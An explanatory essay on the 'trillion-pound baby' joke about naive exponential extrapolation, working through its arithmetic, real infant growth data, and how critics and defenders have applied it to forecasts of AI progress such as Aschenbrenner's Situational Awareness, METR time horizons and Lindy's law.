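# The trillion-pound baby: a joke about extrapolation and its use in AI forecasting

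## The joke and its arithmetic

The trillion-pound baby is a joke about extrapolation, or estimating values beyond the observed data by assuming that the pattern continues. It goes roughly like this: a baby boy weighs twice as much at three months as he did at birth, so by age ten he will weigh 7.5 trillion pounds. The joke spread on X (formerly Twitter) and appears in arguments about artificial intelligence, where much depends on whether a steep upward trend will continue. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of AI forecasts, calls this mistake the "trillion pound baby fallacy".

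No reliable source establishes who first posted the joke, when, or in what exact words. It was circulating by mid-2024, when the journalist Kelsey Piper quoted the punchline as "my baby will weigh 7.5 trillion pounds" in *Two ways to go wrong in predicting AI* (2024). Piper used it to illustrate one of two opposite mistakes, projecting ordinary growth as if it would compound forever. The other is insisting that growth that really does compound is about to level out.

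This kind of joke is much older than X. In *Life on the Mississippi* (1883), Mark Twain noted that the lower river had become 242 miles shorter in 176 years, and calculated that in another 742 years it would be a mile and three-quarters long. In the xkcd webcomic "Extrapolating" (no. 605), a bride had no husbands yesterday and has one today, so she is projected to have more than four dozen by late next month. A reader of Marcus's newsletter posted a link to that strip in an argument over a chart of AI progress. Twain and xkcd both extend a straight line, though, while the baby joke assumes exponential growth.

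### Forty doublings

Exponential growth is growth by a constant factor in each equal period. Linear growth adds a constant amount instead. The time an exponentially growing quantity takes to double is its doubling time, and with a starting weight W₀ and a doubling time T, the weight after a time t is

W(t) = W₀ × 2^(t/T).

The joke sets T at three months, so the boy doubles forty times in ten years, and 2^40 is 1,099,511,627,776, or about 1.1 trillion. A newborn of 7.5 pounds would reach about 8.2 trillion pounds. To reach 7.5 trillion, he would have to weigh about 6.8 pounds at birth, which is an ordinary weight. It may be likelier that the joke starts from 7.5 pounds and rounds 2^40 down to a trillion.

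A weight of 7.5 trillion pounds is 3.4 billion tonnes, about seven times the combined weight of everyone alive (taking eight billion people at 60 kilograms each). Starting from 7.5 pounds, the boy would weigh 120 pounds on his first birthday, 1,920 on his second and about 7.9 million on his fifth. He would gain half of his final weight in the three months before he turns ten.

The physicist Albert Bartlett had a well-known illustration of how late people notice exponential growth, which Toback (2026) retells in *The AI Bottle*. Bacteria that double every minute fill a bottle at noon. At five minutes to noon, the bottle is only 1/32 full, so it still looks 97% empty. Bartlett complained that people notice exponential growth too late because they don't understand it. The baby joke uses the same arithmetic but has the opposite moral, because the baby doesn't keep doubling as the bacteria do.

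Forty doublings also make the answer very sensitive to the doubling time. *Growth parameters* (Guyther, 2013), a short teaching note on paediatrics, has birth weight doubling by four months, not three. At that rate, ten years contain only thirty doublings, and the same 7.5-pound newborn ends up at about 8 billion pounds, roughly a thousandth of the original forecast.

### Which straight line?

Whether forecasts of this sort amount to "drawing a straight line", as people often describe them, depends on the chart's scale. On an ordinary chart, equal distances stand for equal amounts, and the joke's forecast is a steep curve. At age nine the boy has reached only a sixteenth of his weight at ten, so the curve stays near the bottom of the chart for most of his childhood and then rises sharply.

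A logarithmic scale is one on which equal distances stand for equal factors. The step from 10 pounds to 100 is as tall as the step from 100 to 1,000. Taking logarithms of the formula above gives

log W(t) = log W₀ + (t/T) × log 2,

and since log W₀, T and log 2 are all constants, log W rises by the same amount in every equal period. Exponential growth therefore appears as a straight line on this scale. The joke's forecast becomes a tidy diagonal that climbs through about twelve factors of ten in ten years. It looks cautious, even. Nothing in the picture warns the reader that the top of the chart is in the trillions.

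Extrapolating along a straight line on an ordinary chart gives a much lower weight, but one that is still far too high. The boy gained 7.5 pounds in his first quarter, and if he gained the same amount in each of the next 39, he would weigh 307.5 pounds at ten. A formula in Medical Algorithms' *CDC 2000 data for body weight in boys 2-20 years of age*, which approximates growth data from the US Centers for Disease Control, puts the median ten-year-old boy at about 32 kilograms, or 71 pounds. By Guyther's rules of thumb, birth weight quadruples by 24 months and then rises by about five pounds a year, so a 7.5-pound newborn would weigh about 70 pounds at ten.

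So the linear forecast is too high by a factor of a little over four, and the exponential one by a factor of more than a hundred billion. A linear forecast of height on xkcd's *What If?* pages adds about half a metre a year and reaches 5.8 metres (19 feet) by age ten. By Guyther's rules for length, a 20-inch newborn would be about 1.3 metres tall at that age, so this forecast is also too high by a factor of a little over four.

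### How babies actually grow

The exponential fails within the first year. In *Weight-for-age BOYS*, the World Health Organization's growth standard from birth to age five, the median boy weighs 3.3 kilograms at birth and 6.4 at three months. That is a factor of 1.94, so "doubled" is a fair description, but the rounding matters when compounded. Multiplying his birth weight by 1.94 forty times gives about 2.3 trillion pounds, compared with 8.0 trillion if the factor is 2. After three months his growth slows. He weighs 7.9 kilograms at six months, 8.9 at nine and 9.6 at twelve, so his quarterly gains over the first year are 3.1, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.7 kilograms.

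The table compares both forecasts, each starting from a 7.5-pound newborn, with the median weight for boys. The median weights up to age five come from WHO, converted to pounds, and the last one comes from Medical Algorithms.

| Age | Doubling every 3 months (lb) | Adding 7.5 lb every 3 months (lb) | Median boy (lb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| 3 months | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| 6 months | 30 | 22.5 | 17 |
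| 9 months | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| 1 year | 120 | 37.5 | 21 |
| 2 years | 1,920 | 67.5 | 27 |
| 5 years | 7.9 million | 157.5 | 40 |
| 10 years | 8.2 trillion | 307.5 | 71 |

The WHO figures are a standard for how healthy children should grow, but ordinary children grow in much the same way. *Weight in kilograms for persons 3 months-19 years*, a table of US measurements from 1988–1994, gives boys' median weight as 7.3 kilograms at three to five months, 8.7 at six to eight months and 9.6 at nine to eleven months.

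Each doubling takes longer than the last. The median boy doubles his birth weight between three and four months of age and doubles it again between 29 and 30 months, more than two years later. By the CDC formula, the third doubling comes after his eighth birthday. By age ten he has doubled his weight a little over three times, compared with forty times in the joke.

What sort of curve is this? A natural guess is an S-curve, also called a sigmoid, which grows almost exponentially at first and then flattens towards a ceiling. The standard example is the logistic curve. It takes exponential growth and makes one change, which is to multiply the growth rate by the share of room still left. A quantity W with a ceiling K then grows at the rate

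r × W × (1 − W/K),

where r is the growth rate it would have with unlimited room. While W is small the bracket is close to one, and the curve is very hard to tell from an exponential. Growth in absolute terms is fastest when W reaches half of K, and it dies away as W approaches K. Bacteria in a real bottle would follow something like this as they ran out of food and space.

Human growth also loosely follows an S-curve if measured from conception. Cells multiply quickly early in pregnancy, and weight levels off in adulthood, after a teenage spurt that the logistic curve doesn't have. But the near-exponential stretch is over by birth, so the parent in the joke is extrapolating from a later part of the curve. Mistaking the early part for an exponential would be more understandable. Piper makes this point about infants, whose growth she calls "normal growth", and adds that even a true exponential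 levels out eventually.

### Four mistakes in one forecast

The joke is funny partly because it fits so many mistakes into one sentence. A forecast can contain one of them without the others, so it helps to consider them separately.

Two weighings give almost no information about the shape of a growth curve, because exactly one straight line and exactly one exponential pass through any two of them. At age ten, those two curves differ by a factor of about 27 billion. Two extra weighings would have shown that growth was already slowing during the three months that the joke treats as evidence of doubling. The median boy in the WHO table weighs 4.5 kilograms at one month and 5.6 at two, so his weight grows by 36% in the first month, 24% in the second and 14% in the third. Steady doubling every three months would require 26% growth each month.

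A post by dubroy pokes fun at the same habit in talk about computers. People note that computers once filled a room and now fit in a pocket, and they offer those two data points as proof of exponential growth. Computing power did grow exponentially for decades, but two points aren't enough to show it.

Choosing the wrong kind of curve is a different mistake from having too few data points. Someone who weighed the baby every day could still fit an exponential and get a precise doubling time, even though the boy's weight doesn't double at regular intervals. The right kind of curve requires very little data. Guyther's rules use only the birth weight and come within a pound or so of the median weight at age ten.

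The forecast also extends 117 months beyond three months of data, or 39 times the period of observation. At four months, one month past the data, the exponential is only about a fifth too high. By the first birthday it is too high by a factor of nearly six, and by the second by a factor of about seventy. The fact that a trend has held so far is therefore decent support for a claim about next month and much weaker support for a claim about the next decade.

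The last mistake is to ignore what everyone knows about children. Listeners can tell the forecast is absurd without the WHO table or the figure for 2^40, almost entirely because they have met ten-year-olds. We lack that kind of background knowledge when the thing that is growing is new. There are no records of earlier AI industries that started small and matured, so a critic who compares an AI forecast to the baby still needs to give another reason to expect growth to slow, and some idea of when.

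## The critics' case against Aschenbrenner's forecast

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page set of essays on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. In the opening chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he calls it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI models will be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He writes that this doesn't require believing in science fiction and that "it just requires believing in straight lines on a graph".

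### Counting the orders of magnitude

The graph plots effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same performance from a tenth of the computing power, effective compute on the same hardware rises tenfold. Aschenbrenner measures its growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, each equal to about 3.3 doublings.

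His line runs through three OpenAI language models, GPT-2 (2019), GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-4 (2023), and continues to 2027–28. A second vertical axis, on the right, shows human abilities. GPT-2 is level with a preschooler, GPT-3 with an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 with a smart high-schooler. An automated AI researcher or engineer is further up.

Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, Aschenbrenner calculates that GPT-4's training took 3,000 to 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-2's, or 3.5 to 4 OOMs. He credits better algorithms with another one or two. For the years after GPT-4 he assumes about half an OOM a year from each source. His range for the end of 2027 is three to six further OOMs, with a best guess of about five, a factor of 100,000. (Two halves a year for four years make only four, but OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, more than five years before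 the end of 2027.)

Growth of one order of magnitude a year means doubling every 3.6 months, which is nearly as fast as the baby grows in the joke. Aschenbrenner also compares AI to a growing child, one developing at roughly three times the normal pace, and warns that it has just finished high school and will soon threaten the reader's job. But he extrapolates over a period about as long as the GPT models had existed, whereas the joke extends three months of data to ten years. The five orders of magnitude he projects also amount to fewer than 17 doublings, compared with forty for the baby.

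The chart leaves out another kind of progress that he calls "unhobbling", which means removing obvious handicaps that stop a model from using abilities it already has, for example by letting it reason step by step, use a web browser or run code. He cites tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which such changes raised GPT-4's success rate from 5% to nearly 40% on a set of multi-step tasks. The biggest handicap he saw in 2024 was that models could think usefully for only a few minutes' worth of text. He estimates that letting them think usefully for the equivalent of months might improve them as much as three OOMs of extra training compute. He expects unhobbling to turn chatbots into something like remote co-workers.

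But only effective compute follows a straight line here. To forecast an automated researcher from that trend, Aschenbrenner also has to assume that models will keep improving with each OOM, and that the next five OOMs will improve them about as much as the five that separated a "preschooler" from a "high-schooler".

### The axis on the right

Marcus replied the next day in *AGI by 2027?* (2024). Three of his objections are about measurement: what GPT-4 can do, how the two axes relate and where the data points come from. The baby joke doesn't address these, because it assumes the baby's weight was measured correctly. His other two, that progress may not stay steady and that it had already slowed, are about extrapolation.

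Marcus argues that GPT-4 is not equivalent to a smart high-schooler. It does some things better, some worse and very few reliably. He wouldn't hire it as a lifeguard or to work in a restaurant or grocery store, even if it had a robot body, and it doesn't enter science fairs with original ideas or build original computer systems on its own. Aschenbrenner relies mostly on exams, where GPT-4 beat the great majority of high-schoolers, and he concedes that the comparison is "highly imperfect". The lifeguard example is slightly unfair, because his forecast is about work that people can do remotely and he allows that robotics may take longer. Marcus's points about reliability and originality are harder to dismiss, because an AI researcher needs both.

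Marcus also objects that the chart ties its two axes together arbitrarily and so presupposes its conclusion. Someone could move the labels on the right up or down, or space them further apart, without contradicting any of the effective compute figures. In *Where AI predictions go wrong*, published in Vox that same week, Piper (2024) calls the right-hand axis "completely invented". She points out that GPT-3 was much better than elementary-school pupils at most academic tasks and much worse at picking up a new skill from a few examples, which makes it hard to match to a school level. She also asks why the chart puts the automated researcher six OOMs above GPT-4 rather than five, seven or ten.

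At one OOM a year, each OOM that the label moves up delays the predicted date by a year. A label ten OOMs above GPT-4 would be reached around 2032, when Aschenbrenner himself expects the fast growth to be ending. Because growth would then be slower, a slightly higher label could take a very long time to reach.

Piper quotes a reply to Aschenbrenner from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher. Yudkowsky accepts that AGI by 2027 is plausible, but only "because we are too ignorant to rule it out". Nobody knows how far up the axis human-level research is, so 2027 is possible but not necessarily likely, and sceptics can't be confident that three years are too few. Piper sympathises with this position and thinks that both sides are "wildly overconfident".

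The complaint that every data point is "imaginary" goes too far. The compute figures for past models are rough outside estimates. Epoch AI's range for GPT-4 spans a factor of five, and AI companies no longer publish their algorithmic gains, so Aschenbrenner partly infers them from falling prices. But a factor of five is only 0.7 of an order of magnitude, on a line that climbs about ten. Errors of that size could shift the forecast by some months. The human labels, however, aren't based on any measurement, so no one can estimate their error.

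METR has since produced a measured axis, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus and Ernest Davis praise the care that went into METR's tasks but reject this axis too. They note that GPT-4 had a horizon of four minutes, and that one could probably assemble one reasonable set of tasks that put it at 30 seconds and another that put it at 20 minutes.

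That is a good reason not to read much into the four minutes, but it is a weaker objection to the trend. If a different set of tasks multiplied every model's horizon by the same factor, the line on a logarithmic chart would move up or down but keep its slope, so the doubling time would be the same. The forecast would be less reliable if the choice of tasks also changed how fast the horizon grows. Marcus and Davis have some reason to suspect this, since METR's tasks are about software, where companies can easily generate and check extra training material.

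### "Trillion pound baby stuff"

Marcus uses the baby joke to object that Aschenbrenner expects progress to continue at the same rate. He writes that hallucination (making things up), planning and reasoning were unsolved problems. He adds that synthetic data, which models generate for training other models, may be less useful than natural data, and that energy and computing power have limits. He concludes, "Truly trillion pound baby stuff". Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, also argued that the forecast depends on assumptions that need more scrutiny.

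Aschenbrenner had discussed most of these problems, and he is more open about the shortage of data than readers of the joke might expect. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while one large archive of the internet holds about 30 trillion once duplicates are removed. Training on the same text repeatedly helps for a while, but after about 16 passes further repetition adds almost nothing. He writes that without a new method, progress would plateau despite the massive investment.

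Aschenbrenner expects companies to find a way for models to learn more from limited data. He compares a language model in training, which skims a dense maths textbook once, with a student who reads a few pages slowly, thinks about them, and tries problems, failing at some. He also points to AlphaGo, which first imitated human games of Go and then became superhuman by playing against itself. These examples make a solution credible, but they don't show that companies will find one in time for his forecast. His main reason for confidence is that deep learning has overcome every supposed limit so far, which is also an extrapolation. He and Marcus agree that running out of data could stop the trend, but disagree about how likely that is.

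Aschenbrenner's answer on planning and reasoning is "unhobbling". He suggests that a small amount of further training might teach models to check their work, correct errors and pursue long projects. This was a conjecture in June 2024, and the chart does not plot it.

A later chapter, *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, covers power and money in far more detail. Aschenbrenner extrapolates the growth in computing power at half an order of magnitude a year and works out what the largest training cluster (a group of chips working together on one model) would need.

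| Year | Computing power (GPT-4's cluster = 1) | Cost | Electric power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | about $500 million | 10 megawatts |
| 2024 | 10 | billions of dollars | 100 megawatts |
| 2026 | 100 | tens of billions | 1 gigawatt |
| 2028 | 1,000 | hundreds of billions | 10 gigawatts |
| 2030 | 10,000 | over $1 trillion | 100 gigawatts |

Meeting the power demand in the last row would take more than a fifth of US electricity production, which had grown by barely 5% in a decade. Aschenbrenner thinks power is probably the biggest constraint on supply and proposes using natural gas. He calculates that the shale fields around Pennsylvania already produced enough gas to generate nearly 150 gigawatts, and that 100 gigawatts would need about 1,200 new wells and $100 billion of power plants. He also argues that investment on this scale has precedent. Total AI investment of $1 trillion a year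 would be about 3% of US GDP, while private investment in British railways during the 1840s added up to about 40% of the country's GDP. Dubach (2026) judges in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that by May 2026 events had substantially supported Aschenbrenner's technology and infrastructure forecasts, but not his political ones.

If Aschenbrenner's table had one more row, for 2032, the power required would be 1,000 gigawatts, or about twice what the United States generated when he was writing. He doesn't add that row, and in an addendum to the opening chapter he argues that the 2020s are a period of one-off gains. A trillion-dollar cluster is close to the most anyone could afford, and after that spending can grow only about as fast as the economy, around 2% a year. Chip designers can specialise their chips for AI only once. Algorithms will improve more slowly when most of the available talent is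 already working on them. He expects gains of more than ten orders of magnitude this decade and a "slow slog" after the early 2030s, and he thinks that if AGI hasn't arrived by then, it may be a long way off.

Aschenbrenner expects the trend to slow, and he explains what drives it, what might stop it and roughly when. The parent in the joke considers none of this, so the baby is a poor comparison in this respect. But Aschenbrenner expects the slowdown only if AGI does not come first. If it does, he expects millions of automated researchers to compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. That claim is much bolder than his extrapolation to 2027, and no past trend directly supports it.

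### Marcus's view since 2024

Marcus also argued that the trend had already broken. OpenAI had GPT-4 in August 2022, and he could not think of any measure on which a mid-2024 model outpaced GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 had outpaced the best models of 2020. "We are already behind the curve", he wrote. Aschenbrenner said the year had been quiet because the next generation of models was still in development.

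Later models have made this claim out of date. GPT-2's time horizon was two seconds, according to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, and GPT-4's was four minutes, or 120 times as long. By May 2026 the longest horizon was sixteen hours, a figure Marcus himself gives in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026). That is 240 times GPT-4's, after a similar number of years. The post also weakens his old example of building computer systems. He calls Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, "a real advance" and says that Anthropic's Mythos model is "awfully good at coding" compared with its predecessors.

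Marcus doesn't accept that this vindicates the straight line. He objects that success half the time is a low bar and that software isn't general intelligence. He also attributes much of the recent progress to symbolic tools, such as programs that run or verify code, rather than to scaling (training models with more computing power and data). The point about tools would be strong against someone who thought scaling was enough, but it has less force against Aschenbrenner, who listed tools among the unhobbling gains and expected them to matter about as much as computing power.

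In the same post Marcus says he has often used the name "trillion pound baby fallacy", though it is unclear whether he did so before June 2024. In this version the baby doubles in weight in four months and keeps doubling until he leaves for college. Marcus also applies the joke to new targets, including a forecast that Anthropic will have $2 trillion in revenue in 2030 and posts on X that extend METR's trend without limit. He lists several things that could stop the doubling, including shortages of energy and chips, the limits of training models for particular tests, and problems whose answers a computer can't formally check. These are real reasons to expect growth to slow, but he gives no date for any of them.

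Marcus's opinion of near-term forecasts has hardly changed. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) seriously doubts Musk's claim that AI will do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. He notes that in 2024 Musk predicted AI smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. Machines still make things up, he says, and still struggle with many things that smart people can usually do. He still worries about AI, however. In 2024 he recommended Aschenbrenner's manuscript for its warning that the world is badly underprepared for AGI, and Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reports that he still considers industry self-regulation insufficient.

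Marcus has also backed his view with a bet against Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can perform at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't. In September 2026 Marcus said the number solved was "approximately zero", but a panel of judges will make the final count.

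## The defenders' case: forecasters who expected trends to bend too early

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, answers undated warnings like Marcus's in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026). He agrees that nothing grows forever, since even an epidemic runs short of people to infect. But a trend could flatten next month, or in twenty years at a level far above today's. Alexander thinks that people who expect trends to bend right away have a bad record, and he offers three cases: solar power, birth rates and AI itself.

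### Solar panels and birth rates

Solar power is the best-documented example. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes projections every year in its *World Energy Outlook*. Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, plotted them against what countries later installed. His chart shows installations rising steeply while each projection stays roughly flat. According to *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the agency's main scenario kept annual installations at their current level. Each new edition started from the latest, higher figure and then went flat again. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth?* (2017) quotes Hoekstra's complaint that every outlook since 2002 had assumed "the sector would hardly grow or even contract".

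The IEA's forecasts of constant annual installations implied that total solar capacity would grow linearly, when it was growing exponentially. In 2018 the IEA projected that annual installations would decline steadily until 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV*. Countries had installed a little over 90 gigawatts in 2017. In 2025 they installed 664, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026), so annual installations grew by an average of about 28% a year.

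The IEA says in its defence that its scenarios follow from governments' stated policies and aren't forecasts. Many readers used them as forecasts anyway, and the agency had to keep revising them. Carbon Brief's *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision* covers the upward revision for renewables as a whole between 2020 and 2022. A study of every outlook from 1993 to 2022, summarised by pv magazine, found that the agency had been largely accurate about total energy demand but had badly underestimated solar.

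Alexander writes that solar deployment grows at the same rate every year, which was no longer true when he wrote it. Annual installations grew by 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, according to figures in pv magazine. They are now falling. Øvrebø (2026) reports in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* that the IEA expects 547 gigawatts in 2026, down 14% from its own count of 634 for 2025. The analysis firm BloombergNEF expects 556, down from the 649 it still expected in August. Both blame China, which now makes solar producers sell their power on the open market at much lower prices.

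So the trend did bend, but this hardly rescues the old outlooks, since even the reduced figure for 2026 is about six times what countries installed in 2017. A forecaster who predicts a halt every year will be right in the end. And a change in Chinese electricity pricing isn't something that anyone could have read off the curve. (The IEA's new projection for 2030 is 632 gigawatts, so it is once again forecasting little change from the 2025 level. This time BloombergNEF roughly agrees.)

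Alexander also shows a chart on which birth rates fall steadily while successive United Nations projections have them levelling off. The UN must be right eventually, because a birth rate can't go below zero. He grants that the rate may have levelled off in South Korea in 2025, but says that rates in Colombia and Chile are still falling. He doesn't give the size of the errors, so this example supports his argument less well than the solar one does.

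### The Wharton curve

Alexander gives first place to an attempt to find the bend in AI progress. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a preprint from the University of Pennsylvania and its Wharton School dated 9 February, reanalysed METR's time horizons. They took the 15 models that METR counted as the best of their day, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025), and fitted an S-curve:

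h = γ × σ(δ₁d + δ₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here h is a model's time horizon, d its release date and γ the ceiling, while δ₁ and δ₂ set how steep the curve is and when it turns. The best fit puts the inflection point, where the curve is steepest and has reached half its ceiling, at 6 June 2025. GPT-5 came out two months later with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so the implied ceiling is at most about four and a half hours.

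This curve has a much lower mean squared error than METR's exponential (27 against 340), but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, because METR fits the logarithm of the horizon while they fit the horizon itself. On their scale, a one-minute error counts the same for GPT-2 as for GPT-5, though it is thirty times GPT-2's two-second horizon and less than 1% of GPT-5's. The last few models therefore almost entirely determine the curve's shape.

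They also built a mechanistic model that multiplies a language model's basic ability by a boost from training it to reason step by step. Each factor follows its own S-curve. As one technology flattens, the next takes over, so the product can look exponential as long as new technologies keep arriving. Their fit puts the inflection point for basic ability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. In the model, progress then plateaus unless there is another breakthrough.

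On 20 February, eleven days after the date on the preprint, METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to its results. The review *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* puts its horizon at around 12 hours, more than twice the highest ceiling the single S-curve allows. The preprint also leaves out an earlier warning, Claude Opus 4.5, which METR had added in December, according to the update log in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR (2026) put that model's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, though with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours.

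METR's original trend line was also too low. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 50 minutes in February 2025, and doubling every seven months would have brought that to less than three hours a year later. Opus 4.6's result therefore suggests that growth had sped up, which neither forecast allowed for, and is poor evidence for steady exponential growth.

Alexander's mockery is a little unfair, because Ge and colleagues say they aren't offering a rigorous forecast and call continued exponential growth plausible. They don't seem to have replied to him. A later version of the paper, for the machine-learning conference ICML, has a bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract still puts the inflection point in the past, and also calls for stricter evaluation of AI forecasts.

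Curve-fitting of this kind fails for a mathematical reason. A logistic curve falls below the exponential it started on by exactly the share of the ceiling it has reached. At 5% of the ceiling it is 5% below the exponential, a gap nobody could detect in data where the uncertainty about a single model spans a factor of eleven. *Sigmoids behaving badly* describes a paper which found that fitted S-curves tend to predict poorly unless the data already run from before the inflection point to after it. METR similarly explains that it doesn't fit one because tiny changes in the data move the estimated ceiling wildly. The same problem makes a good exponential fit weak evidence that no ceiling is near.

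### Lindy's law

A curve doesn't show how long a trend will last, and Alexander says the best way to estimate that is to understand what drives the trend. An engineer, for example, could have worked out roughly how fast a ramjet can go. With AI, forecasters know what data centres cost, but not why scaling works or how long researchers will keep finding ways around the shortage of data. When we don't understand a process at all, he proposes using Lindy's law and expecting it to last about as long again as it already has.

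The reasoning is about sampling. Suppose a trend will last L years in total, and we come across it at a random moment, when it is t years old. The share of its life that is already over, t/L, is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least s more years if L is at least t + s, or in other words if t/L is no more than t/(t + s). For a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probability of that is

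P(at least s more years) = t/(t + s).

Alexander gives the example of a geyser with a sign saying when it last erupted. If that was ten minutes ago, the chance of an eruption in the next hour is 60/70, or 86%. If it was 100,000 years ago, the chance is about one in 877 million.

He dates the current AI trend from 2019, which made it seven years old when he wrote. The chance that it ends within two years is then 2/(7 + 2), or 22%. The table applies the same formula to the baby and to the trend line behind Aschenbrenner's forecast.

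| Trend | Age | Further time needed | Chance of lasting that long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby keeps doubling to four months | 3 months | 1 month | 75% |
| Baby keeps doubling to six months | 3 months | 3 months | 50% |
| Baby keeps doubling to age ten | 3 months | 9.75 years | 2.5% |
| AI trend, from May 2026 | 7 years | 2 years | 78% |
| AI trend, from May 2026 | 7 years | 7 years | 50% |
| Aschenbrenner's line, June 2024 to the end of 2027 | 5.3 years | 3.5 years | 60% |

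This is a good answer to the joke. The parent extends a trend to forty times its age, and the formula gives that a one-in-forty chance. Someone who extends a seven-year trend by two years is making a far more modest forecast, so it makes little sense to laugh at both for the same reason. But the 60% for Aschenbrenner applies only to the growth in effective compute, not to his claim about what models will be able to do after that growth.

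Even 2.5% is far too high for a trillion-pound child, because the formula uses only the trend's age. It is meant for people who know nothing else about the trend. Nobody knows that little about babies, but it is less clear whether anyone knows that little about AI.

### Problems with the rule

Alexander picked his examples because the forecasters were wrong. They show that people sometimes expect a trend to bend too early, but not how often. Measuring that would require a list of trends chosen without knowing how they turned out, including trends that flattened when forecasters said they would. Alexander himself gives an example of a trend that flattened. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engine, but has stayed at about 3,500 km/h since an SR-71 spy plane set it in 1976. The record had then been rising for about seventy years, so Lindy's law would have given even odds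 that it would rise for another seventy. One miss doesn't refute a probability, but an engineer who predicted in 1976 that the curve was about to flatten would have been right.

The formula also assumes that we meet a trend at a random point in its life, but people may be more likely to notice one late, once it has become famous. Other distributions also fit the slogan equally well. Alexander says that a process will continue "on average" for as long as it has already, but in the formula above that figure is the median, and the mean is infinite. If the mean remaining life equals the trend's age, the standard version of the law (a Pareto distribution with exponent 2) gives a survival probability that is the square of the formula's, which raises the chance of an end within two years from 22% to 40%. Alexander wonders in passing what assuming a Pareto distribution means for AI, and nobody has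 shown that the lifetimes of technological trends follow one.

*Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* quotes a definition that limits the effect to non-perishable things, such as ideas and technologies. The growth in AI's computing power seems rather perishable, because it needs more chips, electricity and money each year than the last, while an idea can survive without them. The rule also predicts a longer future the older something gets, so its forecast is longest just before the end. It would have given bathing machines, the wooden carts that once took swimmers down to the sea, their longest forecast in the year before they vanished.

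The estimate also depends on the start date. If the trend began in 2012, when neural networks started winning image-recognition contests, the chance that it ends within two years falls to 12.5%. But Alexander says the clock runs from the last time the trend changed shape, which seems to have been recent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites METR figures in which the time horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 but every 131 days since 2023. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. OpenAI released its first such model in September 2024, twenty months before the essay. Counting from there, the chance of another change within two years is about 55%. That change could just as well be a further acceleration, because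 the rule covers any break in the trend, not only a slowdown.

The date of the last change may even depend on the units used to measure progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they find that increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models crossed most of the easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a steady line over those two years doesn't necessarily mean steady progress.

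### Who has to supply a model?

Alexander ends by arguing that anyone who says AI will never reach some alarming level should either model what drives AI progress, including the growth of data centres and the speed of algorithmic progress, or explain why they don't use Lindy's law as their default.

It is fair to demand that of someone who says progress will stop soon, but not of someone who says only that it might. Alexander's own rule gives an even chance that the trend breaks within seven years, and a sceptic can accept that figure without modelling anything. The demand should also apply to people who are sure the trend will continue, since they too claim to know more about it than how long it has lasted.

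Some forecasts of a slowdown do meet his standard. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* notes that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and expects a slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027. By then, it argues, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, will take up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. Companies can multiply their spending on reinforcement learning quickly while it is a small part of the budget, but once it is a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. This forecast gives a cause and a rough date, and it predicts slower exponential growth rather than a plateau.

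## When a trend can be extended, and what AI trends have done since 2024

In June 2024, Piper quoted the baby joke alongside Hoekstra's chart of the failed solar forecasts. People arguing about AI kept posting versions of one or the other, and she thought neither settled anything. Forecasters had to estimate how contagious Covid-19 was to predict its spread, and they had to study how factories make solar panels and why costs kept falling to predict how much solar power countries would install. She thinks forecasting AI takes the same kind of work, and that neither drawing trend lines nor mocking them can replace it.

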